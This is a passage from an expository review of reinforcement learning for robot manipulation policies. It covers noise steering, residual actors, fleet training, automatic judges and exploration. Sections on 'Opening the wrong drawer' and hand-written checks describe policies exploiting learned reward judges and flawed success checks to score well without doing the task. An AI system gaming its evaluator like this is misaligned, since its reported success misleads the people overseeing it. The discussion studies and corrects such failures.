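*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) replaces the random draw of noise with a learned choice. In this method, called DSRL, a small policy $\pi_\psi(z \mid o)$ picks the noise and the frozen diffusion policy turns it into an action. Training treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so nearly any RL algorithm can train the small one. This avoids calculating how changes to the large network's weights would alter its many refinement steps, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

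If gripping the left sleeve first works better on this table, DSRL can learn to choose noise that leads the robot to do that. The robot can only do things that the frozen policy could already produce from some noise, which protects it from wild movements during practice but also limits how much it can improve. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on full fine-tuning of diffusion and flow policies, describes a modified version of DSRL that considers several candidates at each decision and uses the critic to choose among them.

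### Editing the VLA's suggestions

Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, use more of the VLA than DSRL does and give the small policy more freedom. Their robot had to drive a small screw, fasten a zip tie, and plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Physical Intelligence presents the method as a tool for precise, delicate tasks that need only minutes or hours of practice, whereas RECAP aims at broad improvement on long tasks.

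They first fine-tuned the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of teleoperated demonstrations per task. On the same data, they trained a network to squeeze the VLA's internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the *RL token*. A second network had to reconstruct the full representation from the token, so the token had to retain most of the information. After that, they froze the VLA and trained a small actor and critic on top of it. The actor receives the token, the positions of the joints or gripper, and the VLA's suggested chunk $\tilde a$. It learns to output a chunk $a$ that minimises

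$$-Q(x, a) + c\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ combines the token with the position readings. The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second penalises departures from the VLA's suggestion, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. To stop the actor from just repeating the suggestion, Xu and colleagues blank it out in half of the training examples.

The small policy controls only the hardest part of the task, which usually lasts 5 to 20 seconds. The VLA picks up the cable and brings it to the port, and during training an operator decides when it hands over to the small policy. The operator also labels each attempt and can take over to make corrections. Further fine-tuning can teach the VLA to time the handover itself.

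Training took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or roughly 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other delays. The robots then did the hardest part of the tasks up to three times as fast, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the attempts after practice were faster than any of the teleoperators' demonstrations, even though the suggestions still came from the VLA that had learned from those demonstrations.

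### One cable, several methods

Xu and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL, DSRL, Xiao and colleagues' residual method, and a form of DAgger on the Ethernet task. They gave each RL method the same amount of data.

| Method | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| RL Token | As high as the base VLA's | About half as many steps as the base VLA |
| DSRL | Similar to RL Token | Much less improvement |
| DAgger | Similar to RL Token | Much less improvement |
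| Residual policy | Failed to learn effectively | – |
| HIL-SERL | Failed to learn effectively | – |

Xu and colleagues blame the two failures mainly on the number of decisions. At 50 commands a second, the hardest part of a task takes 250 to 1,000 steps, and the only reward comes at the end. Q-learning passes credit for a success back one decision at a time, so a policy that decides at every step has to pass it back through hundreds of decisions. RL Token decides on ten commands at once, which reduces the number of decisions to between 25 and 100. When Xu and colleagues made RL Token decide at every step, it couldn't reliably match the VLA it started from. But the VLA is too slow to run 50 times a second, so they also had to drop the token, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of deciding on several commands at once.

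DSRL kept the robot close to the VLA's behavior, including its habit of approaching the port, backing off and trying again. DAgger could only copy people, who aren't especially quick at this task either. Removing RL Token's penalty for leaving the VLA's suggestion lowered performance more than removing any other part. So a good method seems to need enough freedom to find a faster movement without having to search every possible one.

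The developers of the winning method ran this comparison on only one task. The original version of HIL-SERL ran at 10 commands a second and kept the arm inside a limited space. The Ethernet set-up did neither, which put HIL-SERL at a particular disadvantage. The result shows that HIL-SERL doesn't transfer easily to a fast robot without those limits, but not that it fails on robots that have them.

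### Sixteen robots and one policy

A single robot gathers experience slowly and encounters only its own failures. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots from the company AgiBot. Four robots restocked shelves, freezers and coolers in mock grocery settings, and three robots worked on each of four long tasks: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. All 16 ran the same policy and sent finished episodes to a central computer, which kept training the policy and sending out new versions.

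Wang and colleagues' system trains a single policy for all its tasks as episodes come in, whereas RECAP trains a separate policy for each task and retrains between batches. Before the fleet began practising, they trained the policy, a value model and a critic on demonstrations, episodes from older policies, and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise.

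The critic learns from a target that resembles the one in Google's grasping system:

$$y = r_t + \gamma^H\, \mathrm{Quant}_\tau\big(V(o_{t+H})\big).$$

Here $H$ is the length of an action chunk, $r_t$ is the reward collected during it, and $V$ is the distribution of values for the actions that robots or people took in that situation. $\mathrm{Quant}_\tau$ picks a point in that distribution. Suppose four recorded actions have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 (invented numbers). With $\tau = 0.75$, the target uses 0.6. Google's method would search for the best action, and might settle on an untried one that the critic wrongly rates at 1.5. Using a fairly high value from the recorded actions is optimistic, but relies only on actions that have been tried. The system lowers $\tau$ when the distribution is spread out, which makes it more careful in situations it can't predict well.

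The policy then moves towards actions with a high $Q$ while staying near the cloned policy $\pi_0$ from which it started:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid o)\, \exp\big(Q(o,a)/\eta\big).$$

A small $\eta$ lets the critic's ratings dominate, and a large one keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$.

The fleet practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data, and its average score on the four long tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.91. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68, and one that also copied successful practice episodes, including corrections, scored 0.73. The robots' own attempts and the operators' corrections both contributed to the gain.

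Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, but that average mixes two measures. The grocery figures are ordinary success rates. On the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the teas reached the table. If a task had six independent steps, and the robot completed each one cleanly 91% of the time and failed otherwise, it would complete all six only 57% of the time. The real figure may well be higher, because the robot lost some points on steps it completed.

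Wang and colleagues also report that their method beat RECAP, which scored 0.77 on the long tasks. The comparison favours the new method because they adapted RECAP to train one policy for many tasks within the same four hours, whereas Amin and colleagues designed RECAP for one task at a time and used larger batches.

A larger fleet gathers more experience in the same number of hours, but it may not improve proportionately, since the robots may all run into the same few problems. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies this with training fleets of up to 96 robots, keeping the practice time per robot fixed. It also uses no extra action recordings from experts, such as the corrections that Wang and colleagues used.

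### What people supplied

The table lists the human work behind each method, except for choosing the task and doing the engineering, which all the methods need. The test by Xu and colleagues mentioned in the table is the Ethernet comparison.

| Method | Demonstrations | Verdict on each attempt | Corrections | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Tens of thousands of hours in pretraining, plus some for each task | A person | None for T-shirts and shorts; 360 episodes a round for boxes | Resets |
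| HIL-SERL | About 20 episodes per task | A person, in the test by Xu and colleagues | Throughout training | Limits on where the arm can move |
| Residual policy with distillation | Those behind the frozen VLA | A person, in the test by Xu and colleagues | Not part of the method | Setting the size of the adjustments |
| DSRL | Those behind the frozen policy | A person, in the test by Xu and colleagues | Not part of the method | – |
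| RL Token | Those behind the VLA, plus 1 to 10 hours per task | A person | Optional | Deciding when the small policy takes over |
| Learning While Deploying | Those behind the VLA, plus successful episodes recorded by experts | A success or failure label | When an operator judged them necessary | Recordings of deliberate failures |

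## Can a robot practise without people to judge and reset it?

The T-shirt robots needed people to judge every fold and put out fresh garments. For a robot to practise alone, something else has to judge each attempt, reset the scene and choose what to try next. Researchers have handed each of these jobs to software or to the robot itself, and judging has proved the hardest to hand over safely.

### Getting the scene ready again

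Google's tipping bins could reset only one kind of scene. A robot can reset more kinds if it learns to undo its own work. It trains two policies that take turns. One earns a reward for opening a drawer, for example, and the other for returning the drawer to where it started, so each policy leaves the scene ready for the other. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Leave No Trace (2017) and MEDAL++ (2023) as examples.

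Learning to undo its actions takes up time the robot could spend practising the task, and some actions, such as brewing an espresso, can't be undone. Fang and colleagues also point out that a robot that could restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is meant to learn. Retrieving a mug that has rolled into a corner can be harder than hanging it on its hook.

Time spent practising the undo behaviour isn't wasted if that behaviour is useful in itself. Putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out are both worth learning, and each sets up the other. The robot then only has to leave a scene in which it can practise something, rather than restore a particular one.

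A second robot can also do the resetting. Fang and colleagues describe a system called Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a robotic teacher resets a humanoid, scores it, keeps it safe and sets its training schedule. This suits a humanoid, which can damage itself in a fall, but people still have to build and program the teacher.

### Eight tasks on one table

Fang and colleagues combined paired tasks with automatic judging in a system called FIND. Its robot arm works at a table on eight tasks, which form four reversible pairs: stacking and unstacking two cubes, putting one of the cubes in a bowl and taking it out, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a mug tree and taking it down.

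People first recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in total. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on these recordings and then froze it, so practice changes only a residual policy that corrects π0.5's actions. A critic compares each corrected action with the original, and the robot uses the correction only if the critic predicts a clear enough benefit.

Before each attempt, a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and determines which tasks are possible. If the drawer is already open, for example, the robot can't practise opening it. A fixed formula then chooses among the possible tasks. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of successes in the last 20 attempts at task $i$, the task gets the weight

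$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1 - \hat p_i),$$

and the robot picks it with probability $w_i$ divided by the sum of the weights of all possible tasks. Suppose the robot could now open the drawer, take a cube out of the bowl or hang up the mug, and has recently succeeded at these 90%, 50% and 40% of the time (invented numbers). The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so it opens the drawer 8% of the time, takes out the cube 42% of the time and hangs up the mug 50% of the time. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps mastered tasks in rotation, so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at one.

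The vision-language model compares images taken before and after the attempt and classifies it as a success or failure. That result is the reward for the residual policy and also updates the task's success rate.

The average success rate across five independent runs rose from 55% to 71.9%, so failures fell by more than a third. People judged the test attempts, 20 per task at each checkpoint, and the system didn't train on them. The robot improved much less when either the weighting formula or the critic's check on corrections was removed. Fang and colleagues didn't compare FIND with the same amount of practice under a human operator, so it is unclear how much the robot loses by practising alone.

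The robot also needed some human help. In one six-hour run, it made 456 attempts and a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 of the 30 cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. In another seven, objects had become hard to separate, and in the other two, an object had gone out of reach. One person could probably look after several such tables, but couldn't leave them running unattended overnight.

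The rescues mostly followed failures that left objects in positions the training data barely covered. Fang and colleagues say that FIND assumes a fixed list of tasks and a base policy that already has some success at them. The reversible pairs matter too, because many household jobs don't leave the scene ready for another useful task. FIND therefore automates most of the work of improving existing skills, but the robot never adds a task to its list.

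### What a few wrong verdicts do

FIND's judge agreed with human labels on all 100 pairs of images in a separate test, but a judge that is wrong 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Fang and colleagues also chose this model because it did best of five, and the other four scored between 95% and 98%.

Even a small error rate can matter, depending on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a judge is wrong 5% of the time about successes and 5% of the time about failures. If the robot's true success rate is $p$, the share of reported successes that are false is

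$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Reported successes that are false | Reported failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 55% | 54.5% | 4% | 6% |
| 90% | 86% | 0.6% | 32% |

If a robot starts with a 10% success rate and copies every attempt the judge accepts, about a third of the attempts it copies would be failures. At 55%, where FIND started, only 4% would be. A base policy that already succeeds half the time therefore gives the robot more successes to reinforce and makes the judge's approval more reliable.

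Reinforcement learning can tolerate such errors if they are random. The average reward is then $0.05 + 0.9p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, so a better policy still earns more, and the noise mainly slows learning. But real judges tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of attempt, and a policy can learn to produce more attempts of that kind.

### How accurate are today's judges?

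Judges do worse when the robots and tasks vary more than on FIND's table. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The models did well when success depended on which object moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on whether two parts made contact. The models tended to report success when the evidence was unclear.

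The five models in the test that were trained specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues raised the best model's score by only about two points when they cropped the images to the part that decides the outcome.

The models in that test are older than FIND's judge, but newer ones are also less accurate in unfamiliar settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge on about 52,600 attempts. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of a familiar low-cost arm and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots not in its robot training data. Before this training, the model scored 79.4% on the second set, so the training helped only with the familiar arm.

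Chen also measured the probability that a judge scores a random success higher than a random failure (AUROC). On the unfamiliar recordings, AUROC was 0.89 for Chen's judge and about 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Astra saw only four images of each attempt while Chen's judge saw at least ten.

People, too, sometimes can't tell from a recording whether a robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and in 65 of them the outcome was ambiguous. A judge that can only answer yes or no has to guess in those cases.

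Other judges return a running score of progress through the task, which could help a robot identify where an attempt went wrong. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges of both kinds on 1,117 videos of physical robots. When several robots had attempted the same task, the strongest judges picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

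They did much worse at detecting setbacks during an attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, given the images from a video in order, detected 24% of the moments at which the robot lost ground. Given two images at a time, it detected 36%, but about two thirds of the setbacks it reported were false. Such general-purpose models detected dropped objects relatively easily. They usually mistook placing an object in the wrong bowl for progress, because the grasp, the movement and the release had all gone well.

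None of the judges could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best ones are good enough to rank or filter finished attempts, but not to supply a reward at every step. FIND needs only one verdict at the end of each attempt, which is easier to provide.

A judge's score in its developers' own test can also mislead. *TOPReward* (2026) presents a judge that needs no robot training and reports an AUROC of 0.94 for its 8-billion-parameter version on 279 attempts. Liang and colleagues found that a judge of this type and size picked the most complete attempt less often than chance. The two tests used different videos and measures, so they don't contradict each other directly, but the *TOPReward* result is a poor guide to how the judge will do elsewhere.

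Developers can make a judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) describes a vision-language judge that passed too many failed attempts when it answered with a plain yes or no. Its developers then accepted an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced false successes. A stricter judge also rejects more real successes, which is a problem when the robot rarely succeeds.

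### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots that practised with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 as their only source of reward often learned behaviour that raised the models' estimates of progress without completing the task. Such failures are fairly easy to catch, because a person watching a few attempts will see that the robot isn't succeeding.

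In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that is harder to spot, because the robot does get better at its task. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy with scores from Robometer, a learned reward model. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points from 17%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 11 points from 14%. When the reward came from the simulator's own measure of success, the success rate rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

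They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts per row:

| Training in simulation | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer as judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. Robometer had also passed the usual check before training, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures among the starting policy's attempts. But in most of those failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 0.54, barely better than chance.

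Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because of how the training works. Like the method behind the 16-robot fleet, many RL methods train the policy towards high scores while keeping it close to the one it started from. If that limit is tight, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average for all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both were far above the overall average, so both increased, while attempts in which little happened became rarer.

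In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which one of three arrangements would cause training to make the policy stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training eliminated wrong-cube stacks.

The same rule can be used to test a judge before practice starts. A person labels one batch of attempts by the starting policy, between 120 and 512 in these experiments, and checks whether the judge gives any kind of failure suspiciously high scores. A full training run used 5,040 attempts, so this saves most of the labelling but still requires a person.

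Luo and colleagues also found a fix for simulated practice. After each attempt, software moves every object the instruction doesn't mention back to its original place and redraws the images, which Robometer then scores. Opening the wrong drawer therefore adds nothing to the score. In the drawer task, this reduced wrong-drawer failures to about the level reached with the simulator's own measure. A physical robot can't reset the other drawers so easily, but policies trained with the fix kept the benefit when they ran on the arm.

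### Checks written by hand

In a simulator, hand-written rules can replace a learned judge, but they can also be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for flaws in the success checks of 142 simulated tasks from three benchmarks. The model compared each task's instruction with the code that checks for success, then built situations in the simulator where the two should disagree.

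Song and colleagues confirmed 61 flaws in the checks for 49 tasks. Forty let the robot pass without doing the job, and 21 failed it for doing the job in an unexpected way. In one task, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check passed a robot that was still gripping the mouse 21 cm above the stand, because the program tested whether the gripper had received the command to open, not whether it had let go. When they repaired the checks and rescored existing policies, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed.

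Testing a check on expert demonstrations doesn't reveal such flaws, because an expert does the whole job in the expected way. A policy that practises for thousands of attempts is much more likely to come across them.

### Who coaches the robot in CoachSI?

FIND chooses which whole task to practise. A robot halfway through a long task also has to choose its next step, and during practice a human operator often steps in to help. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced that operator with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model that they didn't train for the job. This coach looks at the camera images, picks the next unfinished step from a list that comes with the task, and passes it as an instruction to the policy, which controls the robot's movements.

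The work took place entirely in simulation, in the RoboCasa365 kitchens. The policy was OpenWAM, a world-action model that could already do most single steps but often stalled on tasks that combined several. For example, it might pick up a mug and then do nothing useful for the rest of the attempt.

Tao and colleagues collected 500 stalled situations from OpenWAM and from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* and restarted the policies from each one. With the original instruction, the policies completed the next part of the task within 320 steps only about 3% of the time. Giving them the correct next step instead raised the rate by 10.5 percentage points to about 13%, or 4.6 times the original rate. Most attempts still stalled, which suggests that not knowing what to do next was only part of the problem.

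The coached attempts still made useful training data. Tao and colleagues kept the successful ones, replaced the coach's step-by-step instructions with the original instruction for the whole task, and fine-tuned the policy on them. An earlier system, SOAR, also used a vision-language model to label data that robots had collected by themselves, but the model described the attempts afterwards instead of guiding them.

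They tested each policy in 1,080 attempts at 18 long tasks, in kitchens it hadn't practised in. All the fine-tuned policies trained on the same amount of data:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| Before fine-tuning, with the coach helping during the test | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
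| Fine-tuned on coached successes, coach sees camera images | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The 56.8% figure is more relevant to physical robots, because no program can give the coach an exact description of a real scene. It is about 5 points higher than the result of training on uncoached successes (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.5 points), so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

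The policy did worse when the coach helped during the test, because the coach sometimes redirected attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The coach was still useful for training, because a third of the coached successes started from situations in which the policy failed alone. Training kept those successes and dropped the attempts that the coach had spoiled.

Tao and colleagues say that CoachSI needs no human operator and no reward model. This is true during practice, but only because the simulator resets the kitchen and a program decides which attempts count as successes. Song and colleagues found 18 flaws in RoboCasa365, 17 of which let incomplete attempts pass. A flaw of that kind in any of the 18 tasks would affect both the training data and the test scores. With a physical robot, a person or a learned judge would have to assess the attempts, and something would have to reset the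 kitchen.

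## Can a robot acquire skills that its training data never showed?

FIND's arm and the policies in CoachSI could already do their tasks, or parts of them, some of the time before they practised. Learning an entirely new skill through practice is harder, because a reward can only strengthen actions that the robot tries. A robot that has only seen people tug at a shirt might never try flicking it flat, and so never learn to do it. There are several ways round this problem, and robots have used some of them.

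### Why practice favours familiar actions

The RL methods described so far differ in many ways, but most of them change the policy roughly like this:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\; f\big(A(o,a)\big).$$

Here $f$ is a positive function that grows with the advantage, such as $\exp(A/\eta)$, and $Z(o)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of an action is its old probability times a factor for how well the action turned out, so a probability of zero stays zero, as in RECAP.

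Learned policies rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero. As an invented example, suppose the flick has a probability of one in a million and tugs make up the rest, and the flick works so well that each round of reweighting multiplies its probability relative to a tug's by 20. The flick's probability then rises to 14% after four rounds and 76% after five. A good action can therefore become common quickly once training starts to favor it, but the robot normally has to try the flick before there is any evidence that it works. In 600 attempts with one opportunity each, the chance that it tries even one flick is about 0.06%.

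PPO, which hardly improved the T-shirt robots, inherently has this limit. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO updates a policy only on attempts that the policy itself generated.

Some newer methods drop the value function and compare each attempt with others in a group. The advantage of attempt $i$ is then proportional to $r_i - \bar r$, its own reward minus the group's average. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that with success-or-failure rewards, these differences vanish once nearly every attempt succeeds, and learning stalls. They also vanish if every attempt fails, because every $r_i$ equals the average, so the policy doesn't change no matter how many attempts the robot makes.

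### How long is the wait for a lucky success?

FIND's arm made 456 attempts in six hours, or 76 an hour, and a person had to step in about five times an hour. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At FIND's pace, that gives these waiting times:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average wait, one arm | Average wait, 16 arms | Human rescues along the way |
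|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 hours | 5 minutes | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 days | 8 hours | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 months | 34 days | 66,000 |

These averages assume that the arms work day and night. The robot has a 37% chance of still having no success after the average wait, and it needs three times as long for a 95% chance of at least one. Odds of one in a million are realistic, since a task that needs six movements in the right order has those odds if the robot makes each correct movement one time in ten.

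A simulator running at 240 times real time, the pace of Rudin's simulated walkers, would cut the 18-month wait to a little over two days, provided that it models the task accurately.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Rewarding partial progress is the most direct remedy. In the six-movement task, a robot that is rewarded for each correct movement gets its first reward after about ten attempts. Once it makes that movement reliably, it needs about ten more attempts to find the second. It would find all six in about 60 attempts, plus the practice needed to make each movement reliable, instead of a million. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand learned from such rewards, without any demonstration of how to move its fingers.

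Many small changes can also take a policy far from where it started. Suppose a robot moves a sleeve at 20 cm per second, varying randomly by about 2 cm per second. If the slightly faster attempts get more reward, training raises the average to 22, and the robot starts trying speeds it hardly ever tried before. After ten such rounds it moves at 40 cm per second, which the original policy would practically never have done. Xu and colleagues' Ethernet robot, which learned to plug in the cable faster than any teleoperator had, is probably an example. A policy's support, the range of actions it might try, therefore limits only the next round of training, because the range shifts as the policy changes.

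This works only if every step along the way increases the reward. A half-speed flick leaves the shirt in a heap, so careful tugging gets more reward, and training will steer the robot away from flicking long before it reaches a flick that works. Random variation alone is unlikely to take the robot from tugging to a working flick. The exploration in RECAP, which Amin and colleagues themselves call relatively naive, has this weakness.

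A curriculum divides the gap between what a robot can already do and a new skill into smaller steps. In *VLA-RL* (2025), the reward of a policy in simulation rose steadily, except that it levelled off for a while at each switch to harder tasks. Somebody still has to find a sequence in which each task makes the next one possible, and it isn't obvious what an easy version of flicking a shirt would be.

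Recombining familiar skills needs no new movements. With 20 skills, there are 160,000 ways to perform four in a row, far too many to try at random, but a person or a model trained on web text can often pick a sensible order at the first attempt. Giving the robot those steps as instructions helps because a VLA's actions depend on its instruction as well as on what it sees, so the same movement can be outside its support under one instruction and inside it under another. For example, a policy told to cook a potato may have almost no chance of pulling the handle of an air fryer, but may do so readily when told to pull the handle.

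Finally, the reweighting formula treats each situation separately, and a neural network doesn't. All situations share the same parameters $\theta$, so a training step on action $a$ in situation $o$ also changes the probability of action $a'$ in another situation $o'$. For a small step of size $\kappa$,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid o') \;\approx\; \kappa\, A(o,a)\;\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid o').$$

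The product of the two gradients measures how similarly the network treats the two cases. If it is large, learning to re-grip a slipping towel also makes the robot more likely to re-grip a slipping shirt, even if it has never done so. A critic can generalise in the same way and give a high rating to an action that nobody has tried. These guesses are a source of new behaviour, but they aren't guaranteed to be good, and the robot has to practise to find out whether they are.

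### What AlphaZero had that robots lack

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with random moves and used no human games, so it is a counterexample to the idea that practice only refines skills that people have demonstrated.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the exact rules, so from any position it could list every legal move and calculate what would follow. It looked ahead this way before each choice, and training pushed the network towards the moves that came out best in this search. Trying a move that the network had rated poorly took only a little computing time, and the move could turn out well. The laundry robot has no list of legal moves to search. It outputs 14 continuous numbers 50 times a second, and nobody can calculate exactly how a shirt will land.

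AlphaZero could also start a new game without anyone's help, and the rules determined who had won. A physical robot needs someone to pick up the cube it dropped, and its judge may count an attempt as a success even though the robot used the wrong drawer. A simulator can reset itself and score each attempt automatically, though the score is not always correct. Its rules are also exact, but they describe how a simulated shirt behaves, which may differ from how a real one does.

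The opponent matters most here, because AlphaZero played itself and so always faced an equally strong player. Apart from draws, it won half its games, whether it was a beginner or the best player in the world. A success-or-failure reward carries the most information when the robot succeeds half the time. The reward's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at that success rate and 0.0001 when the robot succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A crumpled shirt doesn't adjust to the robot's skill as AlphaZero's opponent did, so a person or a program has to keep the difficulty right.

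A robot can learn progressively harder tasks through practice if it sometimes succeeds at its current task, the score ranks its attempts correctly, it can easily make more attempts, and success at one task makes a slightly harder one achievable. Simulated walking comes close to meeting all these conditions, but household tasks on a physical robot usually don't.

### What RoboCat needed before it could practise

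*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind policy that retrains on its own attempts. It receives a picture of the finished task instead of a written instruction. For each new task, people record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by teleoperation. A copy of the policy trains on these and then attempts the task many times. The next version trains on these attempts, the demonstrations and all the earlier data, using behaviour cloning rather than reinforcement learning.

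Failed attempts are also useful for training. If the robot tries to put the apple in the bowl but leaves it on the table, the attempt still shows how to reach the outcome in its last image, so training can use that image as the goal. The policy can learn from every attempt this way, but it only learns how to reach outcomes it already produces.

A version of RoboCat trained on fewer tasks had to stack a blue object on a green one with a physical arm, a task its training data didn't cover. Its success rate was 0% before it received any demonstrations, 82% after 100, and 88% after 500. Without demonstrations, the robot had no successes to build on and might have needed months of random attempts to learn what it learned from the first 100.

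To measure how much the robots' own attempts helped, Bousmalis and colleagues trained two smaller models on human demonstrations of four new tasks: this stacking task and lifting an apple, a banana and a peach. One model was also trained on the robots' attempts, and it did better on all four tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether those attempts helped as much as the same number of extra demonstrations would have.

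The gain was in reliability. Bousmalis and colleagues write that the robots' own recordings resemble teleoperation, since the policies that produced them had learned from teleoperators. People also chose the tasks, supplied the goal images and marked the moment of success in the recordings that trained the automatic judge. The experiments cover one round of this loop. Bousmalis and colleagues call the self-improvement "not autonomous", because people start and stop the data collection and no learning happens while the robot acts.

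### Is pushing a banana a new skill?

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, make a stronger claim: that robots can practise their way to skills well beyond those in their demonstrations. Their robot arms push objects around a table with a stick-like tool. The policy comes from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on demonstrations to predict two things: the demonstrator's action, and the number of steps left until the goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the predicted number of steps from situation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for an action is

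$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

An action that lowers the estimate from 40 remaining steps to 37 earns 3 points. When the estimate gets close enough to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success. Nobody has to write a reward formula or judge the attempts, so one person could watch over three or four robots, putting back blocks that fell off the table and shuffling a station's objects if they hadn't been shuffled for five minutes.

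| Success rate | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, physical arms | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Pushing blocks in a simulator, after training on physical arms | 22% | 59% |
| Pushing a banana, physical arms | 63% | 85% |

On the physical blocks, practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded episodes, while quadrupling the demonstrations hardly changed the success rate. This is good evidence that a robot's own attempts can help more than additional demonstrations.

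A robot policy whose demonstrations contained only blocks learned a new skill by practising with a banana. A banana behaves differently from a block because a push in the wrong place spins it round. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the policy had learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips, which stops the spinning.

But the robots succeeded 63% of the time before they had practised with the banana, so the behaviour was well within the range of what they already did. Most of the skill came from the network generalising from blocks to a banana, and practice then removed more than half of the failures. Choosing where to push can fairly be called a new behaviour in a small way, but it is much closer to a new grasp on a familiar garment than to the flick.

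Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the reward also favours situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished, and so keeps the robot near the parts of the task they were good at. This makes practice stable, but it probably also makes it harder to find a solution that passes through situations no demonstrator got into, such as a shirt in mid-air, where the estimate of the remaining steps is little more than a guess.

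The estimate depends on web data. When Ghasemipour and colleagues computed the reward with a model whose image and text parts were trained separately, simulated practice helped less. With a model that had no pretraining, the gains were unreliable and, with few demonstrations, close to zero. The researchers chose the banana task and used demonstrations of block-pushing to shape the reward, which worked on a banana because of captioned images from the web.

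### Recoveries that no demonstration contained

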